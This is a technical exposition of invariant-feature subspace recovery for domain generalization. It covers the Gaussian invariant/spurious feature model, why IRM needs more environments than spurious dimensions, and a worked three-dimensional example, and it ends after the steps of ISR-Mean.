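# Invariant-feature subspace recovery from class means and class covariances

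## Invariant and spurious features in a Gaussian model

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) is a family of algorithms for training classifiers to work on data from sources not seen in training, a problem called domain generalization. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) mentions a typical case, a diagnostic system developed with data from a few hospitals and used in many others. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduced two versions of ISR. Both take labelled data from several sources, find the directions in the data whose relation to the label stays the same across sources, and fit an ordinary classifier on those directions alone. ISR-Mean finds the directions by comparing averages, and ISR-Cov finds them by comparing covariances.

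The standard illustration of a spurious feature is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on desert sand, so the network can reach a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Real systems make similar mistakes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found that recognition algorithms classified cows on Alpine pastures correctly but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. Learned goals can fail in the same way, because a proxy that tracks the intended goal throughout training is a spurious feature. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021)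 rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

### Environments, ERM and IRM

In a single collection of photographs, grass and the shape of the animal both predict the label well, so we cannot tell from the data that grass is the wrong feature to rely on. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose keeping data from different sources separate. An *environment* is a labelled source of training data with its own distribution, such as a country, a hospital, a year or a camera. Suppose 80% of the cows in the first environment stand on pasture, and 90% of those in the second, where the photographer worked in another country. The link between cow and grass is strong in both environments, but its strength varies, while the link between cow and cow-shape stays the same.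 The common practice of shuffling all examples together before training destroys this information.

A feature is *invariant* if its distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and *spurious* if that distribution changes with the environment. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) use "environmental" instead of "spurious" because the label can cause such a feature, in which case the correlation between them is genuine. The later literature on ISR uses "spurious", and here the word means only that the distribution changes.

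Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default way of training, pools the data from all environments and fits the model with the lowest average loss. If grass lowers the average loss, the model will put weight on grass. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Background colour should fail that test, since the best weight to give it differs between the 80% country and the 90% country. A representation that discards the whole input would pass trivially, so IRM also favours low loss among the representations that pass. Working out how many environments IRM needs requires a precise model of the data.

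### The data model

Most of the theory on ISR uses a model from Rosenfeld and colleagues. It has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and E training environments. For each example, the learner has the input x, the label y and the environment index e. The model generates the input in three steps.

The label comes first. In every environment, y = 1 with probability η and y = −1 otherwise.

Next come the latent features, which the learner never observes directly. There are d_c invariant features, which form the vector z_c, and d_s spurious features, which form the vector z_e. (Rosenfeld and colleagues write d_e for the second number.) Given the label and the environment, the two vectors are independent Gaussians:

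z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I)

z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I)

The invariant features are thus distributed around μ_c for the positive class and −μ_c for the negative class, with variance σ_c² in every direction. The spurious features are distributed in the same way around μ_e and −μ_e, with variance σ_e².

Last, a fixed linear map turns the latent features into the input:

x = A z_c + B z_e = Rz, with z = (z_c, z_e) and R = [A, B]

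The *mixing matrix* R is square, with d = d_c + d_s rows and columns, and invertible, so the latent features could be computed from x if R were known. The learner does not know R. In the picture example, x is the pixels, and no single pixel is "shape" or "background".

Only the spurious mean μ_e and the spurious variance σ_e² may change with the environment. The label probability η, the invariant mean μ_c, the invariant variance σ_c² and the matrices A and B stay fixed across all training and future environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues place no prior on μ_e and σ_e, so a future environment may have spurious parameters unlike any in training.

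ISR works with the mean and covariance of x among the examples of one class in one environment, the *class mean* and *class covariance*. Both follow in a line or two. Expectation passes through a linear map, so

E[x | y, e] = A(yμ_c) + B(yμ_e) = y(Aμ_c + Bμ_e)

and the mean of the positive class in environment e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e. For the covariance, the cross terms between z_c and z_e vanish because the two are independent given the label, which leaves

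Cov[x | y, e] = A(σ_c²I)Aᵀ + B(σ_e²I)Bᵀ = σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ

Each expression is the sum of a fixed part and a part that varies with the environment, and the varying part affects x only through B. All of ISR depends on this split. Both classes have the same covariance because the label only flips the sign of the means.

It matters that the mean and covariance are computed within one class. The mean of x over both classes is (2η − 1)(Aμ_c + Bμ_e). When the classes are equally common, this is zero in every environment whatever the value of μ_e, so a method that compared these means across environments would find no difference. The covariance over both classes includes an extra term from the difference between the class means, so it mixes shifts in μ_e with shifts in σ_e².

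Some of the model's assumptions are there for convenience. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that they chose mirror-image means for clarity and that none of their proofs needs them. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* when they extend ISR to more classes. The direction of causation is also a convenience. The model is written as though the label produced the invariant features, but the same joint distribution of y and z_c arises if z_c comes first and determines the odds of y, so the two directions cannot be distinguished from the data. The spherical covariance σ_e²I is a stronger restriction, because the spread of the spurious features can then differ between environments only by a common factor. Chen and colleagues study a version in which each environment has its own general covariance matrix.

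### The target, and how to count what it costs

What should a learner aim for in this model? Rosenfeld and colleagues answer with the *optimal invariant predictor*, the best classifier among those that use invariant features only. Its form comes from Bayes' rule. The log-odds of the positive class given z_c are the prior log-odds plus the log-ratio of two Gaussian densities with the same variance:

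log [P(y = 1 | z_c) / P(y = −1 | z_c)] = log [η/(1 − η)] + (‖z_c + μ_c‖² − ‖z_c − μ_c‖²) / (2σ_c²)

The squared terms cancel and the numerator reduces to 4μ_cᵀz_c. The log-odds are therefore linear in z_c, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and bias log(η/(1 − η)). Logistic regression on z_c would find the same classifier. The weights and bias depend only on fixed parameters, so this classifier is optimal on z_c in every environment. The bias depends on η, so this result requires η to be constant. If cows were more common in one country than in another, the best threshold would differ between the two even if the distribution of shapes given "cow" were the same.

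This predictor is usually not the most accurate one in a given environment. If μ_e is not zero, the spurious features carry information about the label in that environment, and the full Bayes classifier adds the term (2μ_e/σ_e²)ᵀz_e to the log-odds. The reason to omit this term is worst-case error, which can approach 100% for any linear classifier with a nonzero weight vector w on the spurious features. In environments with spurious mean μ_e = −tw and fixed variance, the spurious part of the score shifts further toward the wrong class as t grows, and the error rate approaches 100%, while the error of the optimal invariant predictor stays the same.

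Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case can be a harsh standard, since ERM already does reasonably well when new environments resemble the old ones. The optimal invariant predictor is the right target when we have no idea what the next environment will be like, or have reason to fear that it will reverse a correlation.

Chen and colleagues measure a method by its *environment complexity*, the number of training environments it needs, with unlimited data in each, to reach the optimal invariant predictor. In the model above, this number is d_s + 1 for IRM and ISR-Mean, while two environments can be enough for ISR-Cov.

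Assuming unlimited data separates the effects of having too few environments from those of having too few examples, which can look similar. With finite samples, the measured class mean of an invariant feature differs slightly between environments by chance, so the feature appears to vary when it does not. With unlimited data, the learner knows the distribution in each environment exactly. Any remaining ambiguity comes from having too few environments, and more examples from the same environments will not resolve it. In practice, environments are scarcer than examples. Chen and colleagues expect far more spurious dimensions than invariant ones, and far fewer environments than dimensions of either kind, so they consider it prohibitive to require a number of environments proportional to d_s.

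The number of environments needed depends on how they differ, since a second environment that copies the first adds nothing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, using a related Gaussian model with a continuous label, where each environment has its own coefficients linking the label to the spurious features. No amount of data identifies the invariant subspace if those coefficients are the same in all environments. The data do identify it, except in degenerate cases, when the differences in coefficients between environments span all d_s spurious dimensions. Differences among E environments span at most E − 1 dimensions, so this condition requires at least d_s + 1 environments. Zhou and colleagues present it only as a sufficient condition, and fewer environments may be enough when the spurious variation has more structure.

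### The running example

One small instance of the model serves for all the calculations that follow. It has one invariant feature z_c and two spurious features z_1 and z_2, so d_c = 1, d_s = 2 and d = 3. The input is

x = (z_c, z_c + z_1, z_2)

which corresponds to A = (1, 1, 0)ᵀ and a matrix B with columns (0, 1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 0, 1)ᵀ. The fixed parameters are μ_c = 1, σ_c² = 1 and η = 1/2. There are three training environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. The class means below are those of the positive class, and each covariance matrix appears row by row.

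| Environment | Spurious mean μ_e | Spurious variance σ_e² | Class mean | Class covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 4 | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0), (1, 5, 0), (0, 0, 4) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1) |

All three environments have different means. Environments 1 and 3 have the same covariances, but environment 2 has different ones.

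With these numbers, the optimal invariant predictor has weight 2μ_c/σ_c² = 2 and bias log 1 = 0, so it predicts y = 1 when z_c, the first coordinate of x, is positive. In the positive class, z_c is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the prediction is wrong when z_c falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. This happens with probability F(−1) ≈ 0.159, where F is the standard normal distribution function. By symmetry, the error rate is the same for the negative class. The predictor therefore errs on about 15.9% of examples in every environment, because the calculation does not depend on μ_e or σ_e².

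Classifiers that use the spurious features can do much better than that in some environments. In environment 1 the full Bayes classifier has log-odds 2z_c + 4z_1 and errs on only 1.3% of examples. The same classifier errs on 40% in environment 2 and on 67% in environment 3, where z_1 tends to have the opposite sign.

ERM relies less on the spurious features, because it averages over the three environments. With squared loss it has a closed-form solution, whose score is proportional to 122z_c + 21z_1 + 51z_2, or 101x_1 + 21x_2 + 51x_3 in terms of the input. The next table compares its error rate with that of the optimal invariant predictor, both in the training environments and in test environments like those Chen and colleagues use, which copy the training environments but reverse the sign of the spurious mean.

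| Environment | ERM, training version | ERM, reversed version | Optimal invariant predictor, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 27.5% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 45.2% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 24.6% | 15.9% |

ERM has the lower error in all three training environments, so a developer who compared the two classifiers on held-out data from any of them would choose ERM. ERM has the higher error in the reversed environments, but the developer is assumed to have no data from those. To find the first coordinate of x, a method must use the differences between the training environments, without knowing A or B.

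## Why IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions

In the Gaussian model, IRM's test for invariant features can accept a spurious feature whose distribution changes between environments, because the same classifier can still be optimal in each. Such a feature generally exists when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions.

### The objective and its penalized form

IRM chooses a featurizer Φ, which maps the input to features, and a classifier β, which acts on those features. Let R^e(Φ, β) be the average loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues pose the problem

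minimize Σ_e R^e(Φ, β) subject to β ∈ argmin_β′ R^e(Φ, β′) for every training environment e

A pair (Φ, β) is *feasible* if it meets the constraint. Each constraint contains a minimization of its own, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimize Σ_e [R^e(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β R^e(Φ, β)‖²]

The gradient is zero when β is optimal in environment e, so the penalty measures how far β is from being optimal there. As λ grows, IRMv1 approaches the original problem. Arjovsky and colleagues also fix the classifier at the number 1 and let Φ output the final score. Otherwise an optimizer could shrink Φ and enlarge β by the same factor, which would drive their penalty towards zero without changing any prediction. Fixing the classifier loses no generality for linear predictors, because they prove that a linear score is feasible,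 for some choice of Φ, exactly when multiplying it by a constant cannot lower the loss in any environment.

In the Gaussian model this condition becomes an equation. Leave the bias aside and consider the score aᵀz_c + bᵀz_e. If a score has class means ±m and variance v, Bayes' rule gives 2m/v as its best multiplier. The best multiplier is 1 when v = 2m, so the score is feasible if

σ_c²‖a‖² + σ_e²‖b‖² = 2aᵀμ_c + 2bᵀμ_e for every e

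For each environment, the weights (a, b) that satisfy this equation form the surface of an ellipsoid through the origin. The feasible scores are the points where all E surfaces meet, and this set is not convex. In the running example, the zero score and the optimal invariant predictor's score 2z_c are both feasible, but their midpoint z_c is not, because doubling it lowers the loss. The IRMv1 penalty is zero at both ends of this segment and positive in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function, so IRMv1 is not convex either once λ is large. Gradient descent on either problem can therefore stop at a suboptimal solution. The theorems below assume that the optimizer finds the global minimum of IRM, so the failures they describe are due to the objective itself.

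### A spurious feature with a constant coefficient

The best multiplier 2m/v depends only on the ratio of mean to variance. Both can change between environments without affecting it, provided they change by the same factor. Rosenfeld and colleagues build their counterexample on this. Take a vector p of length one in the space of spurious features. The feature pᵀz_e has class means ±pᵀμ_e and variance σ_e². If

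pᵀμ_e = cσ_e² for every training environment e

with the same constant c, then the best coefficient on pᵀz_e is 2c in every environment.

Suppose a learner has only environments 1 and 2 of the running example, so E = d_s = 2. The spurious means are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the variances are 1 and 4. The two equations are 2p_1 = c and 2p_2 = 4c, so p is proportional to (0.5, 2). Scaled to length one, p is about (0.243, 0.970) and c is about 0.485. The class mean of pᵀz_e is 0.485 in environment 1 and 1.940 in environment 2. The mean and variance of pᵀz_e both rise by a factor of four, so the best coefficient is 0.97 in both environments.

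Since pᵀz_e and z_c are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add. The classifier with score 2z_c + 0.97pᵀz_e is therefore optimal on this pair of features in both environments, which makes it feasible. It errs on 13.3% of examples in environment 1 and 8.2% in environment 2, against 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor. Its logistic loss is also lower in both environments, so it achieves a better IRM objective than the invariant predictor. If the spurious means of environment 2 change sign, the classifier's error there rises to 48.3%, barely better than guessing.

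### The two halves of the theorem

This construction works whenever E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, because the requirement on p is then a solvable system of E linear equations in d_s unknowns. This gives the second half of Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which says that with E ≤ d_s environments, there is a feasible linear featurizer that uses spurious features and has strictly lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, in both logistic loss and error rate. The risk is lower because the classifier is the Bayes classifier for z_c and pᵀz_e together, while the optimal invariant predictor uses z_c alone. When E < d_s, the featurizer can also keep the d_s − E spurious directions perpendicular to all the training means. These directions carry no information about the label in training, so their best coefficient is zero in every environment.

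A feasible solution's gain from spurious features depends on c. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with balanced classes, a predictor that uses only pᵀz_e has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where σ_e c > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. In the running example, σ_e c is 0.49 and 0.97 in the two environments and the right-hand side is 1, so p helps only in combination with z_c. The condition is easier to meet with many spurious dimensions. In simulations with spurious variance 1, it typically held until the number of environments reached about d_s − d_c.

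The first half of the theorem shows that if E > d_s and the environments are non-degenerate, every feasible linear featurizer with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features, and the global minimum of IRM is the optimal invariant predictor. Non-degeneracy consists of two conditions. Suppose the spurious mean of environment a is a linear combination of the others, μ_a = Σ_i α_i μ_i.

- *Means:* the coefficients α_i must not sum to 1. In other words, no spurious mean lies in the affine span of the others, the smallest flat that contains them.
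- *Variances:* the ratio (σ_a² − Σ_i α_i σ_i²)/(1 − Σ_i α_i) must differ between at least two environments.

The two conditions, as written, cannot both hold when E > d_s, although Rosenfeld and colleagues regard both as mild and say that the parameters violating them have measure zero. In d_s dimensions, at most d_s + 1 points can be placed so that none lies in the affine span of the others, so the condition on means fails with d_s + 2 or more environments. Exactly d_s + 1 such means satisfy only one linear relation, Σ_i k_i μ_i = 0, up to scale. Solving it for any environment's mean gives the same ratio, Σ_i k_i σ_i²/Σ_i k_i, so the condition on variances fails. In the running example, μ_3 = −½μ_1 + ½μ_2, and the ratio for environment 3 is 1 − (−½ + 2) = −½, the same as for environments 1 and 2.

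### One more environment when variances differ

The equation for feasible scores shows how to repair the result. Subtracting the equation for environment 1 from the one for environment e removes everything that involves the invariant features:

2bᵀ(μ_e − μ_1) = ‖b‖²(σ_e² − σ_1²)

If all environments have the same spurious variance, the right-hand side is zero and b is perpendicular to every difference between means. With d_s + 1 means that satisfy the first condition, these differences span the whole spurious space, so b must be zero. In this case, Wang et al. and others are correct that IRM needs d_s + 1 environments.

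If the variances differ, treating ‖b‖² as an additional unknown makes the equations linear in d_s + 1 unknowns. E environments give E − 1 equations, so d_s + 2 environments in general position are enough to force b to zero. With d_s + 1 environments, a single nonzero candidate for b remains. It is part of a feasible score exactly when some choice of invariant weights a satisfies the remaining equation.

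In the running example one does. Environment 3 rules out the feature pᵀz_e, whose best coefficient there is 1.46 instead of 0.97. But the score

2.164z_c + 0.267z_1 + 0.8z_2

has a best multiplier of exactly 1 in all three environments. Its error rates are 12.3%, 8.5% and 12.3%, and its logistic loss is also lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor in each. It is in fact the global minimum of IRM for these three environments. When the spurious means change sign, its error rates rise to 24.1%, 41.9% and 24.1%. That is only a little better than ERM, even though E = d_s + 1. A fourth environment in general position would rule this score out.

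The lower bound holds whether or not the variances differ. If E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, IRM's optimum uses spurious features.

### Simulation and the older count

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with d_c = 3 and d_s = 6. They chose the parameters so that the invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. They ran IRM five times, with new spurious parameters each time, and tested the predictors on unseen environments, both as drawn and with the spurious means negated.

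With up to six environments, IRM behaved essentially like ERM: it was accurate on the unseen environments as drawn but failed badly when the means were negated. With seven or more, it did far better on the negated versions and came close to the optimal invariant predictor. A few runs found the invariant solution with only six. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that when E = d_s, the misleading solution is a single point, which an optimizer can easily miss. The same may apply with seven environments, where any remaining misleading score also has only one possible vector of spurious weights.

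Because IRM's objective is non-convex, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned λ and the learning rate. They had to search for one setting that worked in all five runs. The switch between six and seven environments is therefore evidence about what IRM can do when well tuned.

In their original paper, Arjovsky and colleagues showed that more than d − r + d/r environments in general position are sufficient for an input of dimension d and a featurizer of rank r. A featurizer that recovers exactly the invariant features has r = d_c, so this condition requires more than five environments in the running example and more than nine in the simulation. Their theorem covers a different setting, with a linear target and no Gaussian assumption, so its generality accounts for some of the difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues raise two further objections. The count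 grows with d, which for images is the number of pixels, even if a few latent features generate them all. The theorem also does not connect r to the solution that the IRM objective selects.

Arjovsky and colleagues called their count pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. One of these experiments was Colored MNIST, where a handwritten digit's colour predicts its label more strongly than its shape does during training, but the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. This result need not conflict with the lower bound, because colour is a single spurious feature, so two environments already exceed d_s.

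### Which methods the lower bound covers

Several methods related to IRM have the same weakness. REx, for instance, penalizes differences in loss between environments instead of differences in the best classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the spurious variances are equal, pᵀz_e gives the same loss in every training environment, so the REx penalty is zero. If the variances differ, a direction with pᵀμ_e proportional to σ_e instead of σ_e² gives the same error rate in every training environment. Chen and colleagues extend the lower bound for IRM to spurious features with general covariance matrices. Each environment again contributes an ellipsoid through the origin. They prove that if E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, the ellipsoids meet in at least one other point for almost all covariance matrices.

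In some models, IRM can fail even with more environments than spurious dimensions. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) studied a version of Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, one for the digit and one for its colour. In one instance, the digit disagreed with the label 10% of the time, and the colour disagreed 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the training environment. When the colour disagreed 90% of the time at test, IRM with a linear classifier had a squared loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for IRM with an unrestricted classifier. Linear IRM can fail in this way even with infinitely many training environments, because some features pass the invariance test for linear classifiers but would fail it if all classifiers were considered. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a separate failure for nonlinear featurizers.

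The similarity of the environments matters too. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) argues that when training environments are very similar, the IRMv1 penalty for a spurious feature can stay small in training and become large only in the test environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) relaxes the assumptions of the positive result by using a different objective, MRI-v1. Given more than d_s environments in general position, MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from a linear predictor without assuming binary labels or Gaussian noise.

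These limits do not apply to every method. Chen and colleagues match covariances over successive small groups of environments, and the number of environments they need grows only logarithmically with d_s, provided the spurious covariances vary randomly enough. ISR-Cov can succeed with two environments. In environments 1 and 2 of the running example, the class variance of pᵀz_e is 1 and 4, so a method that compares covariances can reject the feature that IRM accepts. If the two variances had been equal, pᵀz_e would have had the same distribution given the label in both environments, and no method could have distinguished it from an invariant feature using the training data.

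## What it means to recover the invariant subspace

ISR chooses its subspace without using the training loss, then fits a classifier. A spurious feature therefore cannot be included because it lowers the loss, as pᵀz_e was under IRM.

The phrase "invariant subspace" is ambiguous because the vectors along which the invariant features enter the input generally differ from the vectors that extract those features from it. ISR finds the vectors that extract them.

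### Entering the input and leaving it

The columns of A are the directions along which the invariant features enter the input, and the columns of B are the directions for the spurious features. In the running example, z_c enters along (1, 1, 0), z_1 along (0, 1, 0), and z_2 along (0, 0, 1).

An *invariant direction* is a vector v that is orthogonal to every column of B, so that vᵀB = 0. Then

vᵀx = vᵀAz_c + vᵀBz_e = vᵀAz_c

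and the spurious features drop out. In the running example, orthogonality to the columns of B forces the second and third coordinates of v to be zero. The only invariant direction, up to scale, is therefore (1, 0, 0), which gives vᵀx = x_1 = z_c.

It is tempting to look for z_c along A instead, since that is where z_c shows up in the data. But projecting x on A gives

Aᵀx = x_1 + x_2 = 2z_c + z_1

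which is contaminated by z_1. A classifier that uses the sign of this score errs on only 3.7% of examples in environment 1. When the spurious mean changes sign there, the two contributions to the class mean cancel and the error rises to 50%.

The invariant directions form a subspace of dimension d − d_s = d_c, the same dimension as the span of A. The two subspaces coincide exactly when every column of A is orthogonal to every column of B. They differ in the running example because A has an inner product of 1 with (0, 1, 0). The synthetic tests that Wang and colleagues ran cannot distinguish them, because the mixing matrix is either the identity or a random orthonormal matrix, and both make A and B orthogonal, so a method that wrongly projected onto the span of A would also have passed.

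### Reading the weights

Researchers who analyse brain recordings make the same distinction. They call a vector that extracts a signal from the measurement channels a *filter*, and the vector that describes how the signal appears in the channels a *pattern*. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) discusses which methods produce weights that a scientist can interpret. Filter weights can be misleading because a filter can put a large weight on a channel that contains only noise.

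Suppose we change the running example so that the input is (z_c + z_1, z_1, z_2). The invariant direction is then (1, −1, 0). The second input contains nothing invariant, but it gets a nonzero weight because subtracting it removes z_1 from the first. In the original example, x_2 contains z_c but gets weight zero. So the weights of an invariant direction do not tell us which inputs carry the invariant features. If the inputs are the pixels of cow photographs, an image of the weights need not look like a cow.

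There is a way to get from the filter to the pattern. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses the formula a = Σ_X w, which multiplies the classifier's weights w by the covariance matrix of its inputs. In the Gaussian model the right matrix is the class covariance, since for any invariant direction v

Cov[x | y, e]v = σ_c²AAᵀv + σ_e²BBᵀv = σ_c²A(Aᵀv)

which lies in the span of A. For v = (1, 0, 0) this is the first column of the class covariance, and it equals (1, 1, 0) in all three environments. The covariance over both classes would give (2, 4, 0) in environment 1, because it mixes in the class means. ISR itself has no need for this conversion, but anyone who wants to know what the invariant features look like in the input does.

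### What the data determine

*Stationary subspace analysis* used this algebra before ISR. It splits a multivariate time series into sources whose distribution stays constant and sources whose distribution changes, which an unknown invertible matrix has mixed together. It compares stretches of the series, called epochs, while ISR compares environments. Without using labels, it looks for a projection whose mean and covariance both vary as little as possible across epochs. *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (2011) points out that this search is non-convex, whereas both versions of ISR get their subspace from an eigendecomposition.

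Blythe, von Bünau and colleagues (2011) explain in *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis* which parts of the mixture can be recovered from the data. Adding a stationary source to a non-stationary one gives another non-stationary source, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two is the "true" one. The stationary sources do not have this ambiguity, because they become non-stationary when a non-stationary source is added. The data therefore determine the span of B and the directions orthogonal to it, but not the span of A.

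In the running example, we could instead define the first spurious feature as z_1′ = z_c + z_1. The input is then (z_c, z_1′, z_2), and A becomes (1, 0, 0)ᵀ, but the data, B and the invariant direction stay the same. The Gaussian model excludes this second description because it requires the invariant and spurious features to be independent given the label, and z_1′ is correlated with z_c. Stationary subspace analysis does not assume this independence. ISR's first step gives the same answer under either description.

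For any vector P_i, P_iᵀx equals (P_iᵀR)z, so the row P_iᵀR lists the weights that P_i puts on the latent features. The main ISR theorems of Wang and colleagues state that the rows for the recovered directions span the invariant latent axes. This holds for every invertible R, because P_iᵀB = 0 leaves nonzero weights only on z_c.

The 2023 paper makes a matching claim about the other eigenvectors, which span the columns of B. According to its Theorem 3, and to equation 42 for the case of too few environments, the rows for these eigenvectors lie in the span of the spurious latent axes. As written, the claim holds only for orthogonal mixing. In the running example, (0, 1, 0) is a column of B, but it extracts x_2 = z_c + z_1, which is partly invariant.

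The algorithms still work despite this mistake because they next take the null space, which is the set of all vectors orthogonal to the ones found. If the vectors found span the column space of B, the null space consists of the invariant directions for any A. The proof of Theorem 3 justifies this step by the orthogonality of the spurious and invariant features, but the step does not depend on it.

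Does removing the span of B throw away useful information? In the running example it discards x_2 and x_3, and x_2 contains a copy of z_c. But x_1 still has z_c in full, and something similar is true in general. Let V be a d × d_c matrix whose columns are a basis of the invariant directions, and let M = VᵀA. The projected data are

u = Vᵀx = Mz_c

The matrix VᵀR = [M, 0] has rank d_c, because V has rank d_c and R is invertible. M is therefore an invertible square matrix, and u contains the same information as z_c.

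### Why any basis will do

The learner does not know M, and ISR does not find it. When d_c is greater than one, even V is not unique, because both algorithms build it from eigenvectors that share the eigenvalue zero, and any rotation of those eigenvectors works equally well.

Wang and colleagues note that this makes no difference to the predictor. Replace V by VU for some invertible matrix U. The projected data change from u to Uᵀu, and a linear classifier that had weights w can switch to weights U⁻¹w:

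(U⁻¹w)ᵀUᵀu = wᵀu

Every input gets the same score as before. Since the fitting step searches over all weights, it finds an equally good classifier in either basis. In the running example, the basis vector can vary only in scale and sign. If the eigenvector comes out as (−1, 0, 0), the fitted weight is −2 instead of 2.

Recovering the subspace does not identify the individual invariant features. If the two invariant features of a cow were body shape and horn length, ISR might return two mixtures of them. More environments would not help, because we can rotate z_c and undo the rotation in A, and the rotated features satisfy the model just as well. Inspecting a particular invariant feature would require information from elsewhere, but a classifier needs only the span of the features.

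### The last step

Both algorithms look for the subspace using only the positive class. They then project the data of both classes from all environments to u = Vᵀx and fit a linear classifier by ERM with the logistic loss. It follows from a general fact about Gaussians that this classifier is the optimal invariant predictor.

Suppose two classes have means m and −m and the same invertible covariance S. The squared terms cancel as they did for the optimal invariant predictor, which leaves the log-odds

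log[η/(1 − η)] + 2mᵀS⁻¹u

so the best weights are 2S⁻¹m. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for any linear mixture of z_c and z_e, with a generalized inverse in case S is singular, and Wang and colleagues cite that lemma at the end of their proofs.

For the projected data, m = Mμ_c and S = σ_c²MMᵀ. The weights are therefore

w = 2(σ_c²MMᵀ)⁻¹Mμ_c = (2/σ_c²)(Mᵀ)⁻¹μ_c

and the score is

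wᵀu = (2/σ_c²)μ_cᵀM⁻¹Mz_c = (2μ_c/σ_c²)ᵀz_c

The unknown matrix M cancels, and with the bias added this is the optimal invariant predictor.

With unlimited data, ERM finds these weights. The logistic loss is lowest when the score equals the true log-odds, which a linear classifier can match because they are linear in u. The loss is convex and its minimum is unique, so the optimizer cannot get stuck elsewhere. Pooling the environments made ERM fail on the full input, but it does no harm here because u and y have the same joint distribution in every environment. For the same reason, the training error is a reliable estimate of the error in any future environment the model allows.

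This last argument requires η to be the same in every environment, as does the optimal invariant predictor. If the class proportions differ between environments, ERM still finds the right weights, because the distribution of u given the label has not changed, but its bias depends on the proportions in the pooled data. For example, if we train the classifier from the running example on balanced classes and then use it where 90% of examples are positive, its bias stays at zero and its error stays at 15.9%. The best bias for that environment, log 9 ≈ 2.2, would reduce the error to 7.0%.

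On real data, Wang and colleagues depart from this recipe by shrinking the data along the estimated spurious directions, for numerical stability, instead of removing those directions. They call the two approaches equivalent, which is true if the shrinking goes to zero. Partial shrinking is invertible, so an unpenalized logistic regression would undo it by giving those directions larger weights. Partial shrinking reduces reliance on them only if the fit penalizes large weights or the original classifier's weights are kept. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the original weights works well in some cases.

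### What the Gaussian assumption is for

The derivation above uses the Gaussian assumption only to make the log-odds linear. Finding the subspace does not require it, because ISR-Mean needs only the class means and ISR-Cov only the class covariances. The formulas for these hold for any distribution of the latent features with the same means and covariances.

Suppose z_c in the running example had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, but kept its means of ±1 and variance of 1. The class means and covariances would not change, so ISR would still return (1, 0, 0). But the log-odds would rise in a straight line between z_c = −1 and z_c = 1 and stay constant outside that interval, a curve that logistic regression can only approximate. Its threshold would still be right by symmetry, but its probabilities would be off. With a lopsided distribution,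 the threshold could be off too. Fitting a more flexible classifier to u fixes this. That is safe, at least with plenty of data, because u contains no spurious features for the classifier to use.

The Gaussian assumption also ensures that any change in the features between environments appears in their mean or covariance, because these two determine the whole distribution. Without the assumption, a spurious feature might change only in its skewness, say, and neither version of ISR would detect it. Stationary subspace analysis has the same limitation. *Geometry-aware stationary subspace analysis* (2016) allows sources of any distribution, but assumes that the changes are visible in the first two moments.

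## Recovery from class means

If v is an invariant direction, vᵀx depends only on z_c, so its class mean is the same in every environment. ISR-Mean finds every vector v for which the class mean of vᵀx is constant across the training environments and treats those vectors as the invariant directions. This works if the environments are numerous and varied enough that no spurious feature keeps a constant class mean.

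### The four steps

Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as follows.

1. In each environment, compute the mean x̄_e of the positive examples. Stack the E means as the rows of a matrix M.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to M. This means subtracting the average row from every row to get a centred matrix M̃, then computing the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C = (1/E)M̃ᵀM̃.
3. Keep the d_c eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
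4. Project the examples of both classes onto these eigenvectors and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

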